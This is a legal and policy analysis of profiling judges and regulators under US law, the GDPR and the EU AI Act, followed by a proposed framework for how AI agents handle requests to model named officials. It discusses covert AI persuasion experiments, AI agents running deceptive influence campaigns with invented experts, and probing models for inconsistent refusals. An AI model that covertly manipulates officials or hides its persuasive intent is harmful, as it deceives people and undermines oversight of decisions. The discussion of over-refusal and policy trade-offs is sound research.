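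EPIC objected to other exemptions while the bill was before Congress, arguing that they would excuse almost all data brokers. For example, companies covered by the federal law on credit reporting don't count as brokers under the Act. Enforcement is also weak, because judges can't sue under the Act themselves. The head of the federal courts' administrative office must usually act through the Justice Department, and a private violator pays damages only after knowingly disobeying a court order. Ciolli found no publicised lawsuits in the Act's first three years. Some information may have been removed voluntarily, since the courts pay a removal service to help judges, but nobody has published a measure of how much remains.

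New Jersey's version has stronger enforcement. Officials can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, or transfer their claims to someone else who sues. This led to as many as 100 lawsuits in one month, some alleging hundreds of thousands of violations.

American courts disagree about whether such laws violate free speech. New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected a journalist's challenge in June 2025. That September, a federal judge struck down part of West Virginia's law because it made people liable without first asking them to remove the information. Ciolli argues that these laws regulate trade in data and so should face a lighter constitutional test than restrictions on speech. That argument suits a broker selling addresses in bulk better than a blogger who sells nothing but must still take down a true fact.

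The federal Act also protects few officials. It doesn't cover patent examiners, legislators, or our tenant's housing judge, who would have to rely on state law. PolicyRisk does describe a bill that would give members of Congress similar protection.

The Act also doesn't protect most of what a secret file would contain, such as a judge's religion, friendships and political views. Because it targets selling and posting, it may not stop someone from compiling even a protected address and a family's routine for private use. An AI agent could do that for one user without publishing anything. Whether the company behind the agent would count as a data broker might depend on whether a court treats a subscription as a sale of the information the agent finds.

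## European data protection law and the AI Act

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to almost any information about a named person, including what a judge decided in open court. It is much broader than the American law that protects judges' home addresses, which doesn't cover most of the other information in a secret file. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for some uses of AI and bans a few others. National law can be stricter. France, for example, makes it a crime to analyse individual judges.

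### When a ruling is personal data

The GDPR, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, for example by analysing or predicting their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The AI Act adopts this definition by cross-reference. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an evaluation must include some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling.

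Suppose our tenant's judge sat in Lisbon. A program that only lists the judge's 100 rulings on late answers processes personal data but probably doesn't profile anyone. It starts profiling when it rates the judge as strict or predicts the judge's next ruling. The French ban doesn't seem to make this distinction.

The GDPR's definition of personal data, reproduced in Advisera's *EU GDPR Chapter 1 Article 4*, covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and a name is the first identifier it lists. The EU's Court of Justice has also refused to exempt people at work. In *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a trainee accountant's exam paper, it held that an examiner's comments are information about both the candidate and the examiner. In *Buivids* (2019), it held that data protection law applied to a video that a man had filmed of Latvian police officers in their station and posted on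 YouTube, even though the officers were on duty. By the same reasoning, a signed ruling is information about the judge as well as the parties, even though it is an official act.

Data about a judge can still be personal data after a code replaces the name. "Orillon", the invented name in the French custody study, still refers to a real judge whom someone with the original files could identify. Figures for a whole court are usually not personal data, unless one judge hears all the cases they describe.

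### What the GDPR requires of someone who profiles a judge

The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, needs one of six legal grounds. Judges will rarely consent, so a private controller will normally rely on *legitimate interests*. The interest must be lawful, the processing must be necessary for it, and the judge's own interests must not outweigh it. Preparing a case is a lawful interest, and judges expect lawyers to read their published rulings, so a count of those rulings will usually meet this test. A file on the judge's divorce will usually fail it, because almost no case requires one.

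The controller must also tell the judge about the data, normally within a month. A lawyer's notes for one client may be exempt, because there is an exception for information that a lawyer must keep secret by law. There is another exception for cases where telling everyone would take disproportionate effort. A company that profiles thousands of judges could try to rely on it, but would still have to protect their interests in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. Judges who know about the data can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. This would help a judge in the position of Judge Emmett in Sydney, whose rulings a research program at first misread.

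IAPP's *Automated Processing*, a glossary entry from an association of privacy professionals, mentions a right to object to profiling. To use it, a judge has to give reasons tied to their own situation, such as threats that followed a ranking. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the judge's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. A law firm with a hearing next month can rely on the legal claim exception, but a vendor would find that harder because most of its profiles don't relate to any claim yet.

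Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It gives a profiled judge little protection, because a forecast of how the judge will rule is not a decision about the judge. An injured person could invoke it if an insurer's software automatically rejected their claim because of such a forecast.

The European Union (2016) extended these duties to companies abroad that monitor people's behaviour within the EU. The duties therefore probably apply to an American vendor that tracks German judges, although a German authority may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office. The duties may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the EU amended the AI Act that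 summer.

### Guessing a judge's politics

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, religion, health and a few other matters. Processing such data is unlawful unless a specific exception applies. The regulation's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, warns that profiling based on these categories is acceptable "only under specific conditions".

The protection for sensitive data also covers inferences. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, the Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name could reveal sexual orientation and so counted as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that this applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. Software that infers a judge's party from past rulings therefore processes sensitive political data even when the inference is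 wrong.

It is less clear whether the rulings themselves reveal political opinions. A judge who grants most asylum claims may be on the left or may simply have had strong cases. Treating every such record as political data would require a special exception for ordinary court reporting, while treating none of them that way would let a vendor avoid the rule by replacing "liberal" with "plaintiff-friendly". A sensible test would be whether the tool takes in or produces a political label. Zheng and colleagues' Supreme Court experiment would meet this test because it uses a conservative-to-liberal scale, whereas a tool that reports only a judge's refusal rate would not.

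Two exceptions are most relevant here. The first covers information that the person has clearly made public, such as the Catalan judges' support for their manifesto, but not guesses about their other views. The second covers legal claims, so a lawyer who asks for a different judge because of the current one's party membership can record that membership.

### Journalists, researchers and private users

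EU countries must make exceptions to the GDPR where journalism and academic expression need them. Each country writes its own, so an article comparing judges may be lawful in one country and legally risky in another. The author doesn't have to be a professional journalist. In *Buivids*, the Court of Justice held that posting a video of police officers could count as journalism if its only purpose was to inform the public.

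Bulk publication has less legal protection. Two Finnish companies published the tax data of about 1.2 million people, although anyone could already look up each person's data at a tax office. Finnish authorities stopped them, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the companies' right to free expression. The case for publishing judges' rulings is stronger than the case for publishing private people's incomes, but the decision shows that a database can be unlawful even if every entry in it is public.

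Researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose, provided they use safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Countries may also limit people's rights to see their data or object to a study. These allowances wouldn't protect a researcher like Zambrano from the French ban.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. A tenant fighting eviction who asks an AI agent about one judge could plausibly rely on this exemption, but not after posting the results online. The company that supplies the agent can't use the exemption for its own processing.

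### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act's first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but did not suspend the existing bans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

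**Predicting crime.** Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that assesses the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Software that flagged a patent examiner as a likely bribe-taker because of debts and temperament would break the rule. Investigators could still use software to help trace an actual payment. The ban doesn't cover a forecast that a judge will refuse a late answer, because that isn't a prediction about crime.

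**Manipulation.** Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal methods and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived, which matters when the target is an official whose decisions affect many people.

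Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes the Commission's idea of "lawful persuasion" as transparent and respectful of the other person's autonomy. An openly argued brief that leads with a judge's favourite precedents fits that description, even if software chose the order.

**Exploiting vulnerabilities.** Article 5(1)(b) applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The harm requirement is similar. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation, so it is doubtful whether a well-paid regulator with gambling debts would qualify. Vanity, grief and a troubled marriage aren't covered, so using AI to exploit them would break the Act only if the method was also manipulative or deceptive.

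Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A bank that refused judges a mortgage because of their asylum rulings would be an example. A table that lawyers use to prepare for hearings normally falls outside the ban, because it uses court data for court purposes and its readers have little power to treat the judge badly.

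**Intimate images.** The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers child sexual abuse material, and the other covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Such images are an obvious way to blackmail an official, and the ban doesn't require proof that they changed a decision.

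The Act also has transparency rules, most of which began to apply in August 2026. Companies that make chatbots, for example, must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A regulator who gets messages from an apparently concerned citizen should therefore be able to find out that an AI is writing them, though someone running a covert campaign will want to hide this.

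### The high-risk list

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but requires their providers to manage risks, document how the systems work, test their accuracy and let humans oversee them. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk in eight areas, including employment, policing and justice.

Point 8(a) lists tools for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar tools for arbitrators and others who settle disputes outside court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61* reproduces the reasons for listing these tools, which include the right to a fair trial and the risks of bias, error and opacity.

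A provider can exempt a system on the AI Act's high-risk list if it only does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, spots patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people can't be exempted, but profiling doesn't make an unlisted system high-risk, however detailed the profiles are.

The rules for listed systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply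 by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain the list in much more detail, but they aren't binding. Their part on general principles notes that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

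### Three tools under both laws

The first tool is a court's own research assistant, which takes a judge's description of the facts of a case, finds precedents and suggests how they apply. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives a nearly identical tool as an example of a high-risk system. Keeping a human in charge doesn't change the classification. The high-risk duties don't apply to a keyword search of case law, although the Commission treats some search engines as outside the list of high-risk uses and others as listed but exempt.

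The court might then add a feature that compares a draft ruling with past decisions and flags anything unusual. This could qualify for the exemption for spotting patterns, as long as it comes after the judge's own assessment and a person properly reviews the result. If the feature also rates how strict each judge is, it profiles the judges and loses the exemption.

The GDPR applies to the court too, but data protection authorities can't supervise courts' judicial work, so another body has to do it. From December 2027 the court will probably also have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

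The second tool is a law firm's forecast of a named judge's decisions. The European Commission states that tools for parties and their lawyers fall outside point 8(a), because lawyers don't act on behalf of the court. None of the bans applies to an ordinary forecast, which doesn't deceive anyone. The firm's main duty under the AI Act is to help its staff understand AI, and almost all its other duties come from the GDPR.

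A version of the tool that inferred the judge's emotions from video of the hearing would be high-risk under a different entry, which covers emotion recognition. The Act also bans most emotion recognition in workplaces, but it is unclear whether a courtroom counts as one when the observer is an outside lawyer. If the vendor sold its forecasts to courts to help judges decide cases, point 8(a) would apply, and the profiling would rule out an exemption.

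The third tool is a covert influence model of a regulator. A company under investigation by a competition authority might hire a campaign firm to collect information on the lead official's speeches, friendships, religion and debts, test messages on a simulation of the official, and send the best ones through invented experts and citizens. All of this would be hard to defend under the GDPR, because the firm has no convincing legitimate interest in deceiving an official, has no exception that allows it to process sensitive data, and hides the file from the official, whom it should notify.

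The manipulation ban probably applies as well, but the authority would have to show that significant harm was likely. The harm is obvious if the campaign persuades the official to approve an unsafe product, but the victims are harder to identify if it gets the company a slightly lower fine. If the campaign firm used AI only to predict which message would work and had employees write and send the letters, it could argue that the people, not the AI system, did the deceiving. That defence would be much weaker if an AI agent invented the experts and sent the messages itself.

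This tool isn't on the high-risk list either. The Commission excludes competition and data protection authorities from the meaning of "judicial authority", so even a regulator's own AI research assistant falls outside point 8(a). Point 8(b), on influencing elections and voters, doesn't apply to a regulator's decision about a company. The Commission also excludes tools that only monitor what elected officials propose in parliament.

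| Tool | GDPR | AI Act bans | High-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's research assistant | Applies, with separate supervision for judicial work | Unlikely to apply | Yes, if it helps apply law to facts |
| Law firm's forecast of a named judge | Usually allows profiles built from official rulings | Unlikely to apply | No |
| Covert influence model of a regulator | Very likely unlawful | Manipulation ban, if significant harm is likely | No |

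The most dangerous of the three therefore has no high-risk duties to meet before its release, while the court's assistant has many. The difference is partly understandable, because a firm that sets out to deceive regulators would be unlikely to file honest paperwork. But enforcement then depends on people who discover the campaign afterwards.

### Whom the profiling rules protect

Much of the AI Act protects people who are subject to decisions rather than the people who make them. Point 8(a) is meant to protect people in court, and the Act gives people rights to notice and explanation when someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. A judge isn't in that position when a law firm forecasts their ruling.

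However, one of the European Commission's examples involves profiling decision-makers. A company uses AI to check whether its recruiters are departing from past hiring patterns, and the system evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The Commission classifies this as profiling the recruiters, so the system can't be exempt. But the Commission says that software can be exempt if it looks for inconsistencies in officials' past decisions on eligibility for benefits without evaluating the staff.

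The entry on employment may protect judges as well. It lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, helps decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocates tasks according to personal traits. If judges count as workers, a ministry that used AI to assess their grant rates before deciding whom to dismiss would be using a high-risk system. So would a court that used AI to assign cases according to judges' leanings. The Commission treats assigning cases by specialisation, workload and holidays as administrative work outside point 8(a), but it doesn't discuss assignment by leaning. National rules on judges' status differ, and the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the employment entry covers judges.

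The Act can protect a judge from profiling by an employer, and its bans protect everyone. But point 8(a) does not cover a law firm that profiles a judge. Although the draft guidelines could change, the Act itself limits point 8(a) to tools for use by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and a lawyer for one side is not a judicial authority and does not act on behalf of one.

### The Council of Europe's guidance

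The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has addressed judge profiling more directly. A non-binding 2018 charter by its commission CEPEJ asks for further study of the practice and favours giving judges detailed analysis of their own work, for their information and exclusive use. Some Australian researchers want to test similar private feedback.

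Later studies found that adding a judge's name improved predictions only slightly, which supports CEPEJ's doubts about profiling as a way to predict an ordinary case. But this doesn't justify keeping the figures from the public, since outsiders have most reason to examine judges who are far out of line with their colleagues.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it. They must take measures to ensure that AI isn't used to undermine judicial independence or access to justice, but each state chooses its own measures. A state could cite the convention to support a ban on profiling, but could equally respond by assigning cases at random and adopting strict rules against threats.

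### Should judge profiling be on the list?

The best argument for listing lawyers' forecasting tools as high-risk is that buyers can't check them. A vendor can advertise 85 per cent accuracy without publishing a test, and few law firms have the data to run one. High-risk status would require the vendor to test the tool's accuracy and state the results in its instructions. Cesta compares misinformation from judicial analytics to misleading conduct in business, which the law already regulates. Confidence in courts matters as much as confidence in markets, and outsiders can't easily verify what a machine-learning system has calculated. Listing would be far milder than the French ban, because the tools would stay on sale.

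The main objection to adding judicial analytics to the AI Act's high-risk list is the lack of evidence. To add a use, the Commission must find that its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It must consider harm that has already occurred, the benefits of the tool, and whether the people at risk are in a weaker position than the user. Cesta finds too little empirical research on the effects of judicial analytics for anyone to judge the size of the risks. A judge is also rarely in a weaker position than the litigant who looks up the judge's record, although an injured person may well be in a weaker position than an insurer that undervalues their claim.

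Another objection is the cost of compliance. A forecasting tool on the list could never be exempt, because forecasting a named judge's rulings is profiling. The same duties would apply to an expensive commercial product and to a free tool built by a tenants' group. The vendor can pay for the paperwork, but the tenants' group may abandon its tool. This would widen the gap in legal knowledge that, as Cesta notes, supporters of judicial analytics hope to narrow.

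Listing would also do little for judges themselves. They would get no new right to see or correct a profile beyond what the GDPR already gives them, and a vendor's accuracy report would not deter anyone who sends threats. Listing best addresses unreliable forecasts, but a narrower rule could do that with less burden by requiring anyone who sells judge-level predictions to publish the results of an out-of-sample test and the score of the same model without the judge's name.

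The Commission could list these tools without a new law by adopting a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission holds this power until August 2029, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments oppose the renewal. But the Commission can use it only for tools in one of the Act's eight existing areas. Tools that profile judges fit under the administration of justice, but tools that profile patent examiners and competition regulators don't clearly fit anywhere, so covering them would probably require amending the Act.

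## What an AI agent should do when asked to model a named official

Outside France, the law lets most people forecast how a judge will rule. The company behind an AI agent therefore largely determines how the agent responds to requests for a forecast.

### The developers' rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish rules on how people may use their AI. None of these rules deals with forecasting an official's decisions, so users have to extrapolate from rules the companies wrote for other problems.

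Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans compiling dossiers on people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It also bans building profiles for sale without the person's agreement, but only if the profile serves another prohibited use. A count of a judge's rulings on answers filed late seems to violate neither ban. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas.

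Anthropic's policy mentions officials mostly to protect them from deception. Users may not hide who is behind a message meant to influence an official, or send officials automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin. The policy also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's decision-making, in wording close to the AI Act's. Anthropic has dropped an earlier ban on all lobbying of officials, so a company can apparently use its models to write an openly signed letter to a regulator.

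Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a separate page of examples, is stricter about private life. It tells users not to have agents build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, whatever the purpose. Personal circumstances include a judge's divorce but not the judge's refusal rate.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They also ban classifying people by their "social behavior" or "personal traits", which could be read as covering a table of strict and lenient judges, although a court ruling is not an obvious example of social behaviour. OpenAI also forbids manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning but not lobbying, so it is unclear whether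 a signed letter to a regulator counts as lobbying.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. It bans harassment, deception, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It has no specific rule on profiling, public figures, or manipulation that stops short of deception. Google may make exceptions for educational or documentary work and where the public benefit is large enough, which could help a newspaper.

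All of these rules are for users, but OpenAI also publishes instructions for its models. Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), a model asked for a mayor's phone number should give the office number but not the personal one. If a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the model should refuse and offer to write one that doesn't target the neighbour personally. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in August 2026 but list no changes to the rules on privacy or manipulation.

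These examples protect an official's private life and guard against exploiting a voter's weaknesses, but they don't settle what a model should do with twenty years of an official's published decisions. The ban on manipulating political views would cover a letter that exploits a legislator's fears about a vote. It applies less clearly to a letter to a housing judge, because whether to excuse a late answer isn't normally a political question.

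Written rules also don't guarantee that models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. An overall score wouldn't show how a model handles requests about judges. A tester could find out by sending the same request many times and changing one detail at a time, such as the source of the data, the user's country or the stated purpose. An especially useful check would be whether a model refuses a tenant but helps someone who claims to work for a law firm.

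### Does knowing the target help?

A profile would be more dangerous if it made persuasion much more effective, and researchers disagree about whether it does. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's personality or politics. These messages had significantly more influence than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate.

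A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to never added more than 1 percentage point to its effect. Telling the model to use plenty of information in its arguments raised the effect more, from about 8.3 points to 10.6. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which highly customised messages did no better than a single basic argument.

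A wrong profile can backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the reader's demographic group beat generic ones in only one of two experiments, while appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. A lawyer who builds a brief around a mistaken idea of the judge could therefore do worse than one who knows nothing about the judge. Such mistakes are likely because most judges' records are short.

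Facts seem to matter more in persuasion than knowing the target. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. When the researchers told the AI to offer facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade, belief still fell by about 12 points, and they detected no loss of effect. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it was much less effective.

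The same seems to be true when AI competes with people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A court that limits the length of briefs may therefore remove some of this advantage, even if it set the limit for other reasons.

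*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

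This doesn't mean that hiding the purpose made the chatbot less persuasive, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was about nothing else. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) isolates the effect of secrecy better. In its experiment, 1,500 people talked to the same chatbot, and only the disclosure varied. One group saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, so secrecy helps a persuader when everything else is equal.

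The subjects of these experiments were members of the public, not officials. A judge knows that each side wants to win, hears the other side and usually has to give reasons that a higher court can check. Knowledge may also offer some protection. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the models in the larger personalisation study had only demographic data or initial opinions. An AI agent could read everything a judge has published, so the 1-point limit may not apply.

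It is also unclear how far the results apply outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) reviews the studies in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and finds no evidence that AI is having this kind of effect in the real world. This is only weak reassurance, because successful covert campaigns would be hard to spot.

Overall, the experiments give an agent little reason to refuse to count a judge's rulings for fear that the count would let a litigant control the judge. They don't show how well threats or blackmail work, since those don't depend on good arguments. An agent therefore has reason to refuse to search an official's private life even if personalised messages hardly work.

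### Three policies

A developer could have its agents refuse all profiling of named officials. The best argument for this is that the official isn't part of the conversation, so the user can say anything about the judge or about their own plans, and the judge can't reply. A flat refusal is also easy to apply and hard to talk an agent out of. Most litigants would lose little, since the judge's name usually adds only a few points to the accuracy of a forecast. But the public would lose much more, because no reporter could use an agent to find a gap like the one between the two asylum judges in Miami.

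Another policy is to allow whatever is lawful, because legislators, unlike AI companies, answer to voters for the rules they make. Courts publish rulings for anyone to read, and nobody gave AI companies the power to decide what people may conclude from them. But the law is too strict in some places and too loose in others. In France, comparing two judges' rulings is a crime. In the United States, a private user may be free to have an agent work out the daily routine of a judge's family.

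A third policy is to draw the line by data, purpose and means. The agent would ask four questions in order:

1. Do the data come from a legitimate source, and do they concern official conduct? Published rulings, court rules and official biographies pass, while a judge's marriage or health usually fails.
2. Does the law that applies to the user, the official and the agent's provider allow the task?
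3. Would the method still work if the official and the other side could see it? A lawyer's notes can stay private, but whatever reaches the official must have an honest sender, and in a contested case the other side must be able to answer it.
4. Is the aim to argue openly or inform the public, and not to put pressure on the official or evade the rules on who decides?

The order matters because the answers get harder to check. An agent usually knows where it found a fact and can look up a law. It can often tell from the plan whether a message hides its sender. It may have only the user's word for the purpose, so it should rely on that last.

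If part of a task fails one of the questions, the agent should decline only that part and can help with the rest. The *Model Spec* gives a similar example in which a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines to help with the forgery but offers to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision.

The main drawback of this policy is that it is less predictable than the other two. Two agents could answer the same request differently, and a user who gets a refusal may not know whether rewording the request would be honest or an evasion. Publishing worked examples would help, as OpenAI already does for phone numbers.

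### Six requests

The table compares the policies on six requests. The first five come from users in the United States.

| Request | Refuse all profiling | Allow whatever is lawful | Ask the four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant asks how a judge treats late filings | Gives only the judge's published rules | Helps | Helps, and explains how reliable the figures are |
| A reporter compares judges' sentences | Refuses | Helps | Helps, and insists on a fair comparison |
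| A lawyer rehearses before a simulated judge | Offers only an invented judge | Helps | Helps, using published opinions |
| A company looks for a regulator's emotional weak points | Refuses | May help | Refuses, and offers the regulator's public record |
| A plaintiff wants to escape random assignment | May help by accident | Refuses only if a rule forbids the plan | Refuses to help defeat the draw |
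| A user in France compares two judges | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, and explains the law |

Under the four questions, the agent can do most of what our tenant wants. It can find the judge's rules, count the judge's rulings on late answers and explain how far she can rely on that count. If the judge refused 80 out of 100 late answers, the underlying refusal rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. The agent can also help her explain the delay truthfully and put her hospital letter first.

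If she asks whether the judge is kinder in the afternoon, the agent should tell her that the evidence is too weak to act on. This is more useful than refusing, which might suggest there is a secret worth knowing. If she wants a different judge, the agent can explain the legal grounds for requesting one. It should not look into the judge's divorce or debts, which fails the first question, or suggest someone who could speak to the judge privately, which fails the third.

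The reporter is comparing judges' sentences using public rulings and intends to publish the method along with the results. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the journalist is pursuing a prohibited purpose, but OpenAI's usage policies have no such exemption. The greater risk is an unfair comparison, so the agent should check that the judges sat in the same court in the same years, received similar cases and decided them alone.

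A careless comparison of judges is generally lawful, so an agent limited only by the law could produce a misleading league table on request. An agent that asks the four questions would not produce one without a warning, because it aims to inform readers. It would also leave out the judges' home towns and families, which the article doesn't need.

A rehearsal based on published opinions passes all four questions, but a cautious agent could still think that developers' rules on impersonation forbid it. Anthropic's examples for agents, for instance, include a ban on impersonating individuals, "private or public", without their consent. The ban appears in a list of harmful content, so it is probably aimed at deception. Labelling every answer as simulated would remove that risk, while cloning the judge's voice would increase it without improving the legal argument.

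The agent should stop if the lawyer starts using the simulation to find out which insult would make the judge lose their temper and have to withdraw. The data are still the judge's public opinions, so this use passes the first question, but it fails the third because the plan wouldn't work if the judge knew about it.

A company's request to find out whether a regulator is lonely, grieving or in debt fails the first question, so the agent doesn't need to examine the company's motives. Under the second policy, an American agent might help, since divorce files and property records are often public and generally legal to read. European data protection law would rule out most of the search. The agent can offer to summarise the regulator's decisions and speeches instead, which will help the company more if it has a real argument to make.

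The request could come from the regulator's own security staff, who want to know what a blackmailer might find, but an agent can't verify this in a chat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* addresses a similar problem with users who ask for political persuasion tailored to themselves. It has the model give general arguments instead, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. The agent could decline to compile the file but explain to the security staff how to remove personal data from brokers' websites.

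Suppose a plaintiff who already wants a particular judge in Dallas asks an agent to prepare ten copies of a lawsuit, file them on different days and withdraw all but the one that goes to that judge. A ban on profiling may not catch this, because the plaintiff isn't asking for information about the judge. The second policy works only if the agent recognises that courts can punish the tactic even though no specific rule mentions it. The four questions are more reliable here, because the plaintiff would never tell the court why they withdrew the other nine copies.

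A plaintiff who simply wants to file in a town with one judge is a harder case. The plaintiff may be seeking an advantage unrelated to the merits, but if the court has jurisdiction, the choice is legal, and the other side can see it and ask for a transfer. The agent should explain where the plaintiff may file and how courts assign cases. Refusing would disadvantage only people who rely on AI, since any experienced lawyer knows the answer. The agent should not help invent a local plaintiff or disguise a claim to get it into that court.

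A request from a user in Lyon to compare two judges' rulings on rent arrears fails the second question. The agent can still explain the legal test for rent arrears and, in a large court, summarise how the court as a whole applies it. The *Model Spec* says that when the law requires a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The user would then know that the omission is due to French law rather than a lack of data.

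The agent's provider needs to decide how far to apply the French rule. The ban may not cover a reporter in Canada who asks about the same two judges, and applying it worldwide would let one country's parliament control what everyone can learn about its courts. But the agent usually knows only where the user appears to be. A provider that operates in France also faces legal risk itself.

### What is different about agents

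Because an agent chooses its own steps, it may go well beyond what the user had in mind. Suppose a café owner asks an agent to get a licence approved and mentions the inspector's name. The agent might reasonably read the inspector's earlier decisions. It might then search more widely for the inspector's name and find a wedding page, a lawsuit over debts and a photograph of a sick child. The owner did not ask for any of this and may not know the agent has it.

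The principles for agents in OpenAI's release notes address part of the problem. An agent should act only within the scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should disclose side effects. But a user who says "do whatever it takes" has arguably agreed to anything, even though the inspector hasn't consented. A better rule is that an agent should not collect on its own initiative information it would refuse to collect on request.

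An agent may still come across a private fact by accident. If it keeps the fact, it may write a warmer or more alarming letter as a result, and neither the owner nor the inspector will know why. The agent should therefore leave such facts out of its notes and long-term memory. Within a single task, it's still difficult to guarantee that the fact won't influence the letter, since a model can't easily ignore what it has just read. A separate agent that has seen only the official record could write the letter instead.

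Harmless pieces of information can also become dangerous when combined. A court calendar, the results of a local running race and a school newsletter are all public, but together they may reveal where a judge's family will be on a particular morning. If an agent divides the work among several helpers, each may see only one harmless search. Rules about purpose can then fail because no single step has a suspicious purpose. The agent that assembles the results should therefore ask the first question again about the finished file. The same problem arises if a user spreads the searches over several weeks, but only an agent that remembers earlier sessions would notice.

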